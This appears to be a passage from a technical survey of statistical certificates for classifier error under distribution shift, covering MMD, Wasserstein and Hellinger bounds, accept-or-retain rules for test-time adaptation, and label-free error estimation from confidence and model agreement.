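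Some kernels are universal, which means that functions in their space can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Staib and Jegelka mention this as a partial answer when the loss lies outside the space. But a good approximation can have an enormous norm. For the exponential kernel, the squared norm of a function g is

½( g(0)² + g(1)² ) + (1/2α) ∫ g′(z)² dz + (α/2) ∫ g(z)² dz.

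If a steep ramp of width w replaces the drop of 1/4, the middle term is about 1/(32αw). With α = 1, a ramp of width 0.01 gives a norm of at least 1.8, and one of width 0.0001 gives at least 17.7. The approximation improves as the ramp narrows, but L grows without limit.

For the error rate, the model's own decision boundary can make the conditional error jump. If a classifier switches from predicting 0 to predicting 1 at a point where label 1 has a probability of 90%, its conditional error falls from 90% to 10%. A randomised predictor can smooth this jump, because different draws switch at different points, but it can't smooth a jump in the label probabilities.

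Stronger assumptions do give a usable L. For the same kernel, Ariq and colleagues show that if f lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most s per unit of z, its squared norm is at most 1 + (s² + α²)/(2α). With α = 1 and an MMD of 0.1, the shift then adds 14 percentage points to the limit if s is 1, but 72 points if s is 10. s has to account for how fast both the loss and the label probabilities change. Choosing s therefore requires knowing how fast the label probabilities change over the whole range of the feature, which a plot of some source data can't establish.

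Another option is to choose a function from the kernel's space that fits the observed losses, since its norm is easy to calculate. But the bound needs the largest error over all inputs, and a close fit at the sampled inputs doesn't limit the error at other inputs.

Rescaling the kernel doesn't help. If every similarity is four times as large, the MMD doubles and the norm of any given function halves. For "always 0", the centred norm falls from 0.679 to 0.339 while the MMD rises from 0.849 to 1.697, so their product stays at 0.576. Changing how quickly similarity falls with distance does change the product, but it requires recalculating both factors.

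The difficulty is much smaller when there are finitely many possible inputs. Let v be the list of conditional losses, K the table of similarities between inputs, and **1** a list of ones. The smallest centred norm is then

L² = vᵀK⁻¹v − (**1**ᵀK⁻¹v)² / (**1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**).

In the two-state example K is the identity matrix, and "always 0" gives 0.9608 − 0.5 = 0.4608, whose square root is 0.679. Labelled source examples of each input are enough to estimate v, with a residual a for the sampling error. Image networks don't fit this case easily, as the attempt with 32 feature clusters showed.

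### Claims that the revision narrowed

The revision no longer describes every term in the bound as computable, as the original paper did. Its bound holds if there are valid limits on the norm and the residual, and the revision states that a universal kernel, the norm of a fitted function or a small residual on a sample does not provide them. The label change η also has to come from an assumption or from labelled target data, for the reasons in the impossibility argument.

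Ariq had also argued that a small MMD helps to preserve the local geometry of the features, and with it the treatment of rare classes. The revision proves that, for any fixed point z, the average squared feature distance between z and the inputs changes by at most 2κ × MMD, where κ² is the kernel's maximum value. Because this bound applies to an average over all inputs, it doesn't control distances between particular images, an image's nearest neighbours or the accuracy for any class.

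A tight bound on the overall error rate can hold even when a model misses every case of a rare class. Suppose 1% of the source inputs are cancers with a familiar appearance, and cancers with an unfamiliar appearance replace all of them in the target. With the equal-or-unequal kernel, the MMD is only 0.01 × √2 ≈ 0.014. If the model recognised every familiar cancer but misses every unfamiliar one, its overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. A guarantee for a rare class needs a distance measured within that class, which requires true labels.

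### MMD sets in robust optimisation

Staib and Jegelka proved the central inequality seven years before Ariq's paper. They showed that, for a loss in the kernel's function space, the worst-case risk over an MMD ball of radius ε is at most the risk at its centre plus ε times the norm of the loss. They wanted to train better models through distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the model with the lowest worst-case risk. The inequality gives a reason to minimise the average training loss plus a penalty on the norm.

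Their radius covers only the difference between a training sample and its own distribution. For a kernel no larger than 1 it is

ε = ( 2 + √(2 ln(1/δ)) ) / √n,

which is 0.044 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A ball based on KL divergence would not work for this purpose, because it contains only distributions over the same n examples. A Wasserstein ball can contain the true distribution, but in high dimensions its radius shrinks very slowly as n grows.

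They also found a case in which the norm can be controlled. In regression with a Gaussian kernel and squared loss, suppose the true function and the fitted one both have norm at most Λ. Their limit on the risk is then the training loss plus

(8Λ²/√n) × ( 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/2) ).

With Λ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this adds 0.18. The result matches a standard bound up to a constant, but it assumes that the true function is smooth enough to have a small norm. Their only experiment is a synthetic one-dimensional regression problem, where a penalty suggested by the theory gave better predictions than the usual one when well tuned. They don't report a certified error for a shifted target.

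### Wasserstein balls

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used a Wasserstein ball, which can include inputs that never occur in the source. They start from a formula that turns the search over distributions into a search around each example. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z, typically the squared distance, and let ρ be the permitted average cost. Then

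worst-case risk = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E[ φ_γ(Z) ] }, with φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of { loss(z) − γ·c(z, z₀) }.

One can think of an adversary who moves each example to increase the loss but incurs a penalty of γ per unit of transport cost. Any choice of γ gives a valid upper bound, and the smallest of these bounds equals the exact worst case.

In the two-state example, moving an input from 0 to 1 covers a distance of 1 and raises the conditional loss of "always 0" by 0.96. At γ = 0.96 the adversary gains nothing by moving inputs, so the average of φ is the source error, 0.212. With ρ = 0.6, the limit is 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.212 = 0.788. The same formula gives 98% for "always 1" and 2% for "copy X", matching the worst case in all three rows of the earlier table.

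These figures assume that when an input moves, it takes on the label probabilities of its new position. In supervised learning, Sinha and colleagues often consider an adversary who can alter the input but not its label. That suits the problem they mainly address, imperceptible changes to an image that fool a network, but it doesn't suit the two-state shift. With labels fixed, every distribution in their set has the same share of each label as the source, while the share of label 1 rises from 21.2% in the source to 78.8% in the target. The target is therefore outside the set for any radius, and the certificate doesn't apply to it.

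Finding the maximum in φ is hard for neural networks, and NP-hard for those built from ReLUs, the common units that set negative values to zero. Sinha and colleagues therefore require the loss to be smooth in the input. If γ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss, the maximisation has a single peak and simple gradient steps find it. But a large γ also makes the term γρ large, so they describe their guarantees as suited to small or moderate shifts. Their training procedure took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

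### Hellinger balls for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, removed the smoothness requirement. Their certificate needs only a bounded loss and its mean and variance on the source, so it applies to the error rate of any network. The ball uses the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(p_i q_i),

where the sum runs over all input-label pairs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap.

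The proof treats the square roots of the probabilities as a vector of length 1, so two distributions differ by an angle. For the error rate, their formula is equivalent to

target error ≤ sin²(u + v), where sin²u = source error and cos v = 1 − H²,

provided that u + v is at most 90°. In the two-state example H² is 0.2 and v is 36.9°. "Copy X" has u = 8.1°, so its limit is sin²(45°) = 50%. For "always 0" the limit is 81.2%. "Always 1" has u = 62.6°, which takes the sum past 90°, and the method gives no limit below 100%.

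The limit for "copy X" is much higher than with the other two balls because this ball also includes changes to the labels. If the inputs keep their source frequencies but the label flips half the time, H² is again 0.2 and "copy X" has an error of exactly 50%. Weber and colleagues point out this gap. Even if a user knows that only the inputs have shifted, the limit still covers every other change of the same size.

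| Ambiguity set | Main requirement | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copy X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD ball | Covariate shift and a known norm | 78.8% | 136.4% | 2% |
| Wasserstein ball, labels following inputs | Covariate shift and a loss that can be maximised | 78.8% | 98% | 2% |
| Hellinger ball | Bounded loss | 81.2% | None | 50% |
| Actual target error | | 78.8% | 21.2% | 2% |

The method scales far better than the alternatives. Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, on ImageNet. They describe these as the first non-vacuous certificates for a problem of that size, and the largest dataset they list for earlier certificates is MNIST. The limit on error still depends heavily on the size of the shift. For a model with a source error of 15%, the formula above gives a limit of 26% at H = 0.1 and 54% at H = 0.3, before any allowance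 for sampling.

In one experiment, the limit was nearly exact. The digits 0–4 were green and 5–9 were red in the training set, and the test set swapped the colours. The network learned to use the colour, so it was perfect on the training colours and failed on the swapped ones. For a mixture with 10% swapped images, the formula gives a limit of 10%, which is about the error of a network that gets all of those images wrong. Tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of Yelp reviews used 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies. The limits held but were clearly above the actual errors, partly because random changes seldom produce the worst case.

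They also compared their certificate with two based on the Wasserstein distance, including the one from Sinha and colleagues, using small networks and two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points. As they moved the clouds further, the certificate from Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous. Both Wasserstein certificates also loosened as the networks grew, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. The overlap matters because without it the Hellinger distance, like total variation, is 1 however small the change to each image, and the Hellinger certificate is vacuous.

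### Choosing the radius

In all these experiments, Weber and colleagues either chose the radius or knew it from how they built the shift. In deployment, someone has to estimate it. Under covariate shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the inputs, but Weber and colleagues call estimating it from realistic data a largely open problem. MMD is much easier to estimate, which is the main practical argument for Ariq's choice, but the MMD bound requires the norm, which the Hellinger certificate does not.

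Past shifts can also guide the choice. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) takes data from several distributions, computes the average kernel features of each, and fits a small ball around these averages, with a penalty for any that lie outside. The ambiguity set is then every distribution whose average features fall within the ball. A hospital group could in principle build such a set from its existing scanners, and the radius would then reflect how much its scanners have differed. A new scanner might still fall outside the set. The group could check for this with unlabelled images if the ball describes inputs alone, but it would need labelled images if the ball describes inputs together with their labels.

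## Certifying that an update beats the unadapted model

A limit on a model's worst-case risk helps someone decide whether to use the model at all. After a TTA update the choice is different, because the released model is still available and will handle the next batch unless the updated one replaces it. What matters then is the excess risk on the target, which is the candidate's risk minus the baseline's:

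excess risk = R_target(candidate) − R_target(baseline).

A negative excess risk means the update helps. If the baseline is wrong 60% of the time and the candidate 50%, the excess risk is −10 percentage points, even though both models are poor. An older version of this idea comes from work on sequential decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) looked for strategies guaranteed to do at least as well as an existing one. Their method departs from the existing strategy only where their model of the system is accurate.

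### Bounding the difference directly

One way to bound the excess risk is to subtract a lower bound on the baseline's risk from an upper bound on the candidate's. Ariq and colleagues show with a small example how loose the result can be. The input is 0 or 1, and the target may contain any mixture of the two. The baseline has an expected loss of 0.2 at X = 0 and 0.8 at X = 1, and the candidate has 0.1 and 0.7, so the candidate is better by 0.1 on every input. But the candidate's highest possible risk is 0.7 and the baseline's lowest is 0.2, so the bound on the excess risk is 0.5. The excess risk could be that high only if the candidate received all ones while the baseline received all zeros. Comparing the two models on the same inputs gives the correct excess risk, −0.1.

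Unknown labels cancel in the same way when two classifiers make the same prediction for an image. Both are right or both are wrong, so the image can't affect the difference between their error rates. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, proves that a joint comparison never needs more labels than one based on separate intervals, if the labels are read in the same order for both comparisons.

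### The paired source term and the effect of the shift

The certificates in the revised paper by Ariq and colleagues split the target excess risk into three parts:

target excess risk = source excess risk + effect of new input frequencies + effect of changed labels.

For the source part, developers run both models on the same labelled source examples and record +1 when only the candidate is wrong, −1 when only the baseline is wrong, and 0 otherwise. After rescaling these values to lie between 0 and 1, they can apply a PAC-Bayesian bound to the average. They must fix the list of possible candidates before they see these examples.

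In the two-state example, replacing "always 0" with "always 1" gives a source excess risk of 0.788 − 0.212 = +0.576, so the update looks much worse than the unadapted model on source data. On the target, the excess risk is 0.212 − 0.788 = −0.576, and the update removes most of the errors.

The input frequencies explain the reversal. At X = 0 the candidate's error rate is 0.96 higher than the baseline's, and at X = 1 it is 0.96 lower. The shift lowers the frequency of X = 0 by 0.6 and raises that of X = 1 by the same amount. Its effect on the excess risk is therefore

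(−0.6 × 0.96) + (0.6 × −0.96) = −1.152,

and 0.576 − 1.152 = −0.576. The labels contribute nothing here because their probabilities at each input stay the same.

The radial certificate uses only the size of the shift. It replaces the sum above with the norm of the loss difference multiplied by the MMD, as in the absolute bound of the previous section. The norm is 0.96 × √2 = 1.358 and the MMD is 0.849, so the product is again 1.152, but now with a plus sign. The directional certificate keeps the sum, signs included, and adds an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 labelled source examples and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the average results over 1,000 simulated repetitions were:

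| Term | Radial | Directional |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on source excess risk | +0.612 | +0.612 |
| Effect of the input shift, with sampling allowance | +1.205 | −1.099 |
| Effect of changed labels | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate | +1.817 | −0.486 |
| True target excess risk | −0.576 | −0.576 |

The accept-or-retain rule deploys the candidate only if the certificate is at or below a negative margin chosen in advance, and otherwise keeps the baseline. With a margin of 0.30, the rule accepted the candidate in all 1,000 repetitions using the directional certificate and in none using the radial one. Ariq and colleagues also tried two other targets, one on which the two models were equally good and one identical to the source, where the update does harm. The rule never accepted the candidate on either target, whichever certificate it used.

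If the assumptions hold, the rule has at most a 5% chance of accepting an update that misses the margin. That bound covers only one decision, so an operator who applies the rule after each of 100 batches has to divide the 5% among them, which leaves 0.05% for each and makes every limit looser.

Pairing and direction both matter in practice. With samples of 2,000, the paired directional certificate led to acceptance 99% of the time, compared with 1% for a version that bounded the two risks separately. With samples of 500, the paired version led to acceptance only 3% of the time. The sampling allowance used to get −0.486 relies on there being only two inputs. The general MMD radius would give about −0.42, which still clears the margin.

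The example favors the certificate because it assumes the label probabilities are known exactly. With those probabilities, the models can be compared without most of the theory, by weighting each model's error at each input by that input's new frequency. With samples of 500, this simpler calculation led to accepting the update 84% of the time. The example is therefore stronger evidence that direction matters than that this particular certificate is needed.

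### Why the size of the shift cannot justify the update

The radial certificate fails here however much data it has, and so would any other formula that uses only the target's maximum distance from the source. Such a bound must hold for every distribution within that distance, including the source itself. On the source, "always 1" is worse than "always 0" by 0.576, so no valid upper bound on this difference over the whole set can be below +0.576.

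The same argument applies to any update and any distance. A rule that uses just an upper limit on the shift can accept only updates that already improve the model on the source, and many useful updates don't. In You and colleagues' experiments, for example, Tent slightly lowered accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images. The rule would have to reject that update for every target, including those where it cuts error by dozens of percentage points.

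A lower limit on the distance would exclude the source from the set. In the two-state example, knowing the exact distance would even reveal the target, because a frequency of 0.2 can rise by 0.6 but can't fall by 0.6. This happens only because there are two inputs with unequal frequencies. If both were equally common in the source, a shift of any possible size could go in either direction, helping one constant rule and hurting the other.

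The size of the shift is sometimes enough to certify an update that also lowers the source error. Replacing "always 0" with "copy X" lowers the source error by 19.2 points. Ignoring sampling error, the radial certificate is negative, and so certifies the update, as long as the frequency of X = 1 changes by less than 0.2. For the full shift of 0.6, the certificate is +0.384, so the rule would keep "always 0". However, "copy X" is at least as good on both inputs and would cut the target error from 78.8% to 2%.

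### Results on forest data and corrupted images

The directional certificate also needs a fairly large gain. In a simulation with eight possible inputs, Ariq and colleagues found that it always led to acceptance when the best update would remove 40 or 80 points of error, but never when the best update would remove 9.8 points. In the 9.8-point cases, a direct audit led to acceptance 68% of the time with 2,000 labelled target examples and every time with 10,000.

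Their test on real data used Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a patch of land from map features such as elevation. They grouped the patches into 8 or 32 clusters and let the classifiers see only the cluster, to make the theorem's finite list of inputs realistic. They created some artificial targets by reweighting the patches by elevation. Other targets came from a different geographic area, where the labels within a cluster could also differ.

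The certificate led to the rejection of every update. In the planned 32-cluster experiment, always adapting raised the error in every repetition for one of the geographic shifts, by 2.75 points on average. Rejecting the updates avoided this harm, which reached 5.66 points in an exploratory version with more flexible candidates. But never adapting would have done exactly as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the certificate can tell good updates from bad ones. There was also little to gain, since the best available candidate reduced the error by less than a point on average in every setting. With 10,000 target labels, a direct audit accepted some of these small improvements and made no harmful choices.

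In the exploratory experiment, the chosen candidate was actually 1.76 points worse than the baseline on the target, while the certificate's upper limit on that difference was 8.28 points. The limit was loose because the source comparison, the input frequencies and the label audit each added an allowance of a few points. An update would therefore have needed a gain of several points to pass.

On photographs, the certificate was useless. Ariq and colleagues adapted a shadow copy of a network with Tent while the original stayed in service, then decided whether to swap them. The average errors on images held out of the decision were:

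| Policy | CIFAR-10-C (27 runs) | ImageNet-C (9 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 30.8% | 85.7% |
| Follow the certificate | 30.8% | 85.7% |
| Always adapt | 13.4% | 67.0% |
| Let a labelled audit decide | 13.8% | 67.0% |

No update passed certification, so the results with the certificate match those for never adapting. The feature clusters also failed to meet the theorem's conditions, described earlier. The clean ImageNet images were unavailable, so the team used slightly brightened ones as the source. The team therefore presents these runs as a diagnostic and warns against using the numbers to justify deployment.

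The bound also ranked the updates badly. Under the mildest defocus blur, Tent raised the error by about a point, and the bound on excess risk was 38.9 points. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, Tent lowered the error by 46.5 points, and the bound was 88.6. Larger shifts increased the bound, but they also left Tent more errors to remove.

The audit used labels for a separate fifth of the images. On CIFAR-10-C it accepted 15 of the 27 updates and rejected all three that raised the error by more than a point. It also rejected the updates under moderate blur, which would have lowered the error by about 5.5 points. Rejecting helpful updates made its average error slightly higher than that of always adapting, which had the lowest average error but included the three harmful updates.

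The preprint's posted source files contain no experimental code or raw results, so outsiders can't use them to rerun the experiments. The proofs don't depend on the code, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic behind the main two-state figures. For the Covertype and image results, readers have only the team's own account. The certificate never accepted a useful update in those experiments, so the reported results are unlikely to be biased in the method's favor. The pattern of small harm under mild corruption also matches what Guha Majumdar and Saha found independently. The team reports that no valid certificate fell below the true excess risk in 416,725 evaluations. The missing code matters most for this claim, and many of those evaluations share data.

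### Audits where the two models disagree

Changed labels are the part of the excess risk that unlabelled inputs can't reveal, but only some of them matter for the comparison. With two possible labels, a change at a given input can affect the excess risk by at most

2 × (change in the probability of label 1) × (1 if the models disagree there, 0 if they agree).

On inputs where the adapted and unadapted models agree, a change in the labels affects both error rates equally. An audit comparing the two models can therefore leave out those inputs, even if their labels have changed completely.

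Ariq and colleagues tested this with identical source and target inputs, so the MMD was exactly zero. The baseline always predicted 0, and the candidate predicted 1 for a quarter of the possible inputs. On the source, the candidate was 41 points worse. They then changed the target labels in different regions and gave each audit 2,000 labelled target examples. The figures below are for their strongest changes:

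| Where the labels changed | True excess risk | Limit on label effect, auditing everywhere | Limit on label effect, auditing disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the models disagree | −0.410 | +1.014 | −0.729 |
| Where the models agree | +0.410 | +1.180 | +0.035 |

When the labels changed where the models disagreed, the update became helpful, and the localised audit accepted it in all 100 repetitions. The global audit never accepted it, because it penalised the size of the label change regardless of direction or location. When the labels changed elsewhere, the update remained harmful and both audits rejected it.

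Auditing only the inputs on which the candidate and the unadapted model disagree saves labels only if those inputs are easy to find. When they made up 1% of the target inputs, collecting 2,000 labelled disagreements meant screening about 200,000 unlabelled inputs. At that rate of disagreement, the candidate was only 0.9 points better overall, and the certificate never led to acceptance. Raising the number of labels to 20,000 hardly changed the certificate, so most of the remaining uncertainty must have come from its other terms.

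### When direct labelling is better

Someone who has target labels can also skip the certificate and compare the models on them. With u randomly chosen target examples, one candidate and a 5% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality gives

target excess risk ≤ observed difference in error + √( 2 ln 20 / u ).

In the two-state example, comparing the candidate directly with the unadapted model on about 740 labelled target examples gives a limit of −0.486, the same as the directional certificate. The certificate used 10,000 labelled source examples, 10,000 inputs from each distribution and exact knowledge of the label probabilities. The direct comparison needs no kernel, norm or assumption about how the labels changed. It also did better in the experiment with rare disagreements, where the two models disagreed on 5% of inputs and the candidate was 4.5 points better. The direct comparison with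 2,000 labels led to acceptance in every repetition, while the certificate with a targeted audit did so in 2%.

A direct comparison can also use the fact that the two models' losses cancel wherever their predictions agree. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 new images and the updated and unadapted models disagree on 500. Labelling those 500 gives the difference in error for all 10,000. The sampling allowance is then 2.4 points, compared with 10.9 points if the hospital labelled 500 images at random. The same method works for any loss that depends only on the prediction and the label, so a missed cancer can count for more than a needless recall.

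In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama found that labels for the cases where two models disagreed were always enough to tell which was more accurate, but never enough to tell which was better by a score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Two models can make the same mistake with different confidence, so that score also depends on labels for the cases where they agree. Finding the better model by that score took 56–57% of all labels on average.

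The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are positive with the share of positive items that are flagged, has a similar problem. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two models disagree on three items, only one of which is positive. The first model flags all three and the second flags none. Both models flag three of the other seven items and leave four unflagged. If the other three positives are among the four items neither model flagged, the first model scores 0.20 and the second scores 0. If they are the three items both models flagged, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.86. The labels for the disagreements are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which model has the higher F1 score.

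A few more labels usually resolve this. On batches of 500, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues needed about 75 labels on average to choose a model guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the better F1 score. Each guarantee covers only its own batch. Extending it to future patients would require a random sample and an allowance for chance, as in the formula above.

### Checks that do not give a certificate

Several methods from 2026 decide whether to adapt without bounding the probability of a harmful choice. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions for individual images before and after prompt adaptation with TPT. On ImageNet and a set of satellite images, more than 90% of the adaptations either left the answer's correctness unchanged or made a right answer wrong. The paper's rule skips adaptation when altered copies of an image produce similar predictions.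 On ImageNet, it skipped about 85% of adaptations with no loss of accuracy, which saves a lot of computation. But altered copies can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement doesn't bound the error.

*Not Every Correction Helps* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GAIN, a method that tries to estimate the improvement itself. GAIN keeps running averages of the target features for each class and uses them to propose a corrected prediction. It then estimates how much the correction would lower the expected loss if a second, more cautious estimate of the label probabilities were right. The larger this estimated gain, the further the final prediction moves towards the correction. The true gain depends on the true label probabilities, which the method doesn't have, and Zhang and colleagues say that their estimate is not a lower limit on it. The class averages also come from the model's own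 predictions, so persistent mistakes can affect both the correction and its estimated gain.

Language models have an advantage here because they predict the next word, and ordinary text supplies that word as the label. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) uses this to decide which updates to keep when a model continues to learn from text it has generated. Keeping every update made two small models much worse at predicting human-written text. The paper's rule, Settlement, keeps an update only if it doesn't raise the loss on a separate passage of real text. It accepted 22 of 936 updates for one model and 18 of 312 for the other, and both models ended up performing about as well as they would have with no updates.

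Settlement can also let useful updates through. On a stream of real text, it accepted 89 of 113 updates. In a simulated shopping task, where Settlement used the task's reward in place of text, the model completed 18.5% of the tasks, compared with 16.0% without updates and 10.5% when it kept every update. Settlement therefore beat both fixed policies, a comparison that Covertype couldn't provide. However, Luo and colleagues compare losses on one passage without allowing for chance, so an update can pass by luck.

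### When, how far and in which directions to adapt

Tomoya Wakayama's *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (June 2026) analyses which update to compute, whereas an accept-or-retain rule judges one already computed. In the paper, a language model takes some gradient steps on a few worked examples in its prompt, then answers a new question. The examples have labels, but most TTA methods lack them. The theory also assumes squared loss, changes small enough for a linear approximation, and normally distributed signal and noise. It measures each model's excess risk against the best possible prediction given the prompt, so comparing an update with the unadapted model means subtracting one excess from the other.

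The model's errors on the examples contain a real signal about the new task and some noise. Gradient descent corrects a fraction of these errors along each direction,

1 − (1 − ρλ)^T,

where T is the number of steps, ρ is the scaled step size and λ is how strongly the adjustable weights affect that direction. If s is the ratio of signal to noise, the best fraction to correct is s/(1 + s).

Suppose ρλ is 1/2. One step corrects 50% of the error, and three steps correct 87.5%. One step is ideal when the signal and noise are equally strong, and three are ideal when the signal is seven times as strong as the noise. If the noise is nine times as strong as the signal, the ideal correction is 10%, so a single step overshoots. The expected squared distance from the best prediction is then 16 times what it was without adaptation. Along one direction, adapting helps only if the correction is less than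 twice the ideal one.

Therefore, no fixed number of steps T can suit every prompt, and with enough steps the model fits all the noise it can. Wakayama proposes choosing T by how well the corresponding Gaussian model explains the errors in the prompt, and proves a PAC-Bayesian guarantee for this choice. The guarantee concerns the fit of that Gaussian model and doesn't bound the error on the new question.

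The choice of which weights to adjust matters because gradient steps can't correct errors in directions that those weights don't reach. The best directions are the ones that the examples give information about and that also affect the answer to the new question. In tests with a small language model, adjusting the parts of the network with the most influence on the examples tended to improve the fit to those examples but often didn't improve the answer.

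The gains were modest. Each task was to use ten examples, some with random labels, to infer a hidden number added to each digit. Over 2,000 tasks, the mean squared error was 0.0747 without updates, 0.0734 with eight steps every time and 0.0719 when the method set the number of steps. The method also tended to take fewer steps when the labels were noisy, as it should under the theory. The theory does not cover entropy minimisation or pseudo-labels, because estimating the signal requires true errors, which cannot be computed without labels.

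## Estimating error from confidence and disagreement

A network is often less confident than usual on inputs it gets wrong, and other networks often give different answers. Several methods use these two signs, which can be observed without labels, to estimate target error without measuring the distance between the source and target distributions. Most return an estimate that can be too low as easily as too high, but one returns an upper bound that depends on a single assumption about the labels.

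### Average confidence and its change

A network's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to its top class. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence on target inputs, which would be exact if the network were calibrated there. After a shift, networks are usually overconfident. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore used the change in confidence:

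estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

Overconfidence cancels out of the change in confidence if it is equally large on both distributions. In the two-state example, suppose "always 0" is 98% confident when X = 0 and 51% confident when X = 1. Its average confidence falls from 88.6% on the source to 60.4% on the target. Average confidence alone gives an estimated target error of 39.6%, and adding the drop in confidence to the source error gives 21.2% + 28.2% = 49.4%. Both estimates are well below the actual error of 78.8% because the rule is 51% confident when X = 1 but right only 2% of the time.

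The change in confidence is itself a measure of the shift. Unlike MMD or total variation, it compares the averages of one function, the model's own confidence, instead of searching a collection of functions for the largest difference. It also keeps its sign, which they don't, so it can predict an improvement.

Guillory and colleagues compared the change in confidence with several distances. For each measure, they fitted a line to the accuracy drops of ImageNet networks on labelled, artificially corrupted pictures and used it to predict accuracy on other data. On new types of corruption, the change in confidence and the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of features, both had an average error of 3.9 percentage points. On natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames, the change in confidence was off by 5.0 points and MMD by about 10. Average confidence, used without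 fitting, was off by 9.2 points. Assuming that accuracy stays the same was off by 23 points, and classifiers trained to tell source from target, which domain adaptation theory uses to estimate its divergence, did not do significantly better.

The 5.0 figure depends on the labelled corruptions. Without them, the estimate from the change in confidence was off by 7.2 points, still better than any of the distances. The distances' failure on natural shifts matches Schneider and colleagues' finding that their line relating distance to error transferred poorly from one corruption to another.

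Confidence can also give poor estimates of error. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that its creators chose because a classifier got them wrong, the estimate from the fitted change in confidence was off by 38.9 points.

### A threshold fitted on source data

Garg and colleagues count confident predictions instead of averaging confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

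1. Give each held-out source example a score, either the confidence or the negative entropy of the prediction.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error.
3. Estimate the target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold.

For the version of "always 0" above, any threshold between 51% and 98% puts 20% of source inputs below it, the closest possible match to the source error of 21.2%. On the target, 80% of inputs fall below the threshold, close to the actual error of 78.8%. ATC needs confidence only to rank the inputs correctly, so it doesn't matter that the 51% confidence was much too high.

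On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ATC with entropy was off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 11.1 for the change in confidence and 11.9 for average confidence. On corrupted ImageNet images, the figures were 4.9, 7.9 and 8.5. In both cases, Garg and colleagues had first corrected the networks' confidence on source data by temperature scaling.

They also prove that ATC estimates accuracy exactly in a simple model where a classifier relies on one dependable feature and one misleading one, and the shift changes only how often the misleading feature agrees with the label. If the dependable feature also covers a narrower range in the target data, ATC overestimates accuracy.

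Labelled examples of past shifts help only partly. On a dataset of living things, Garg and colleagues used shifts among familiar subtypes to fit a correction to the change in confidence, then applied it to unfamiliar subtypes. The correction cut the estimate's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC was off by only 10.2 points without one.

### Agreement between models

Across many datasets, networks that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target, and the relation is close to a straight line after rescaling:

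Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, spreads out values near 0% and 100%. Finding *a* and *b* this way requires target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the rate at which pairs of networks agree usually follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Their method runs a collection of networks on both distributions, fits the line to the agreement rates, and applies it to each network's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy.

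For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95% source accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The agreement line maps this to 1.192, which corresponds to an estimated target accuracy of 88.3%. The line through the true accuracies had a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, which gives 87.4%.

A refined version of the method, which also uses each network's own agreement rates on the target, had average estimation errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight datasets where the linear trend was strong. The trend did not hold on two others. On one of these, Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, the squared correlation (R², which is 1 for a perfect line) was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, and the average estimation error was 5.5 points. Users can therefore tell from a scattered agreement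 plot that the estimate may be unreliable, a check that confidence-based methods don't provide.

The method needs at least three networks, though they can be snapshots from a single training run. With snapshots, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on a new collection of CIFAR-10 images and 3.6 points on a new collection of ImageNet images. The lines for agreement and accuracy also seem to match only for neural networks, since they differed for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

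Baek and colleagues observed the match empirically and do not claim it is universal. If the labels flip while the inputs keep their source frequencies, every pair of models agrees exactly as often as before. The agreement line is then perfect, with a slope of 1, and the estimated accuracy of "copy X" is 98%, although its actual accuracy is 2%. The confidence-based estimates don't change either, for the reasons given in the impossibility argument.

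### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

The critic method of Rosenfeld and Garg, outlined earlier, turns disagreement into an upper limit. Let h be the model in use and h′ any other classifier. The disagreement discrepancy is the increase in their disagreement from source to target:

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Treat the true labels as one more classifier, y*. Disagreeing with y* means making an error, so target error = source error + Δ(h, y*) exactly.
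2. Nobody can compute Δ(h, y*) without target labels. Instead, train a critic h′ to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, which makes Δ(h, h′) large.
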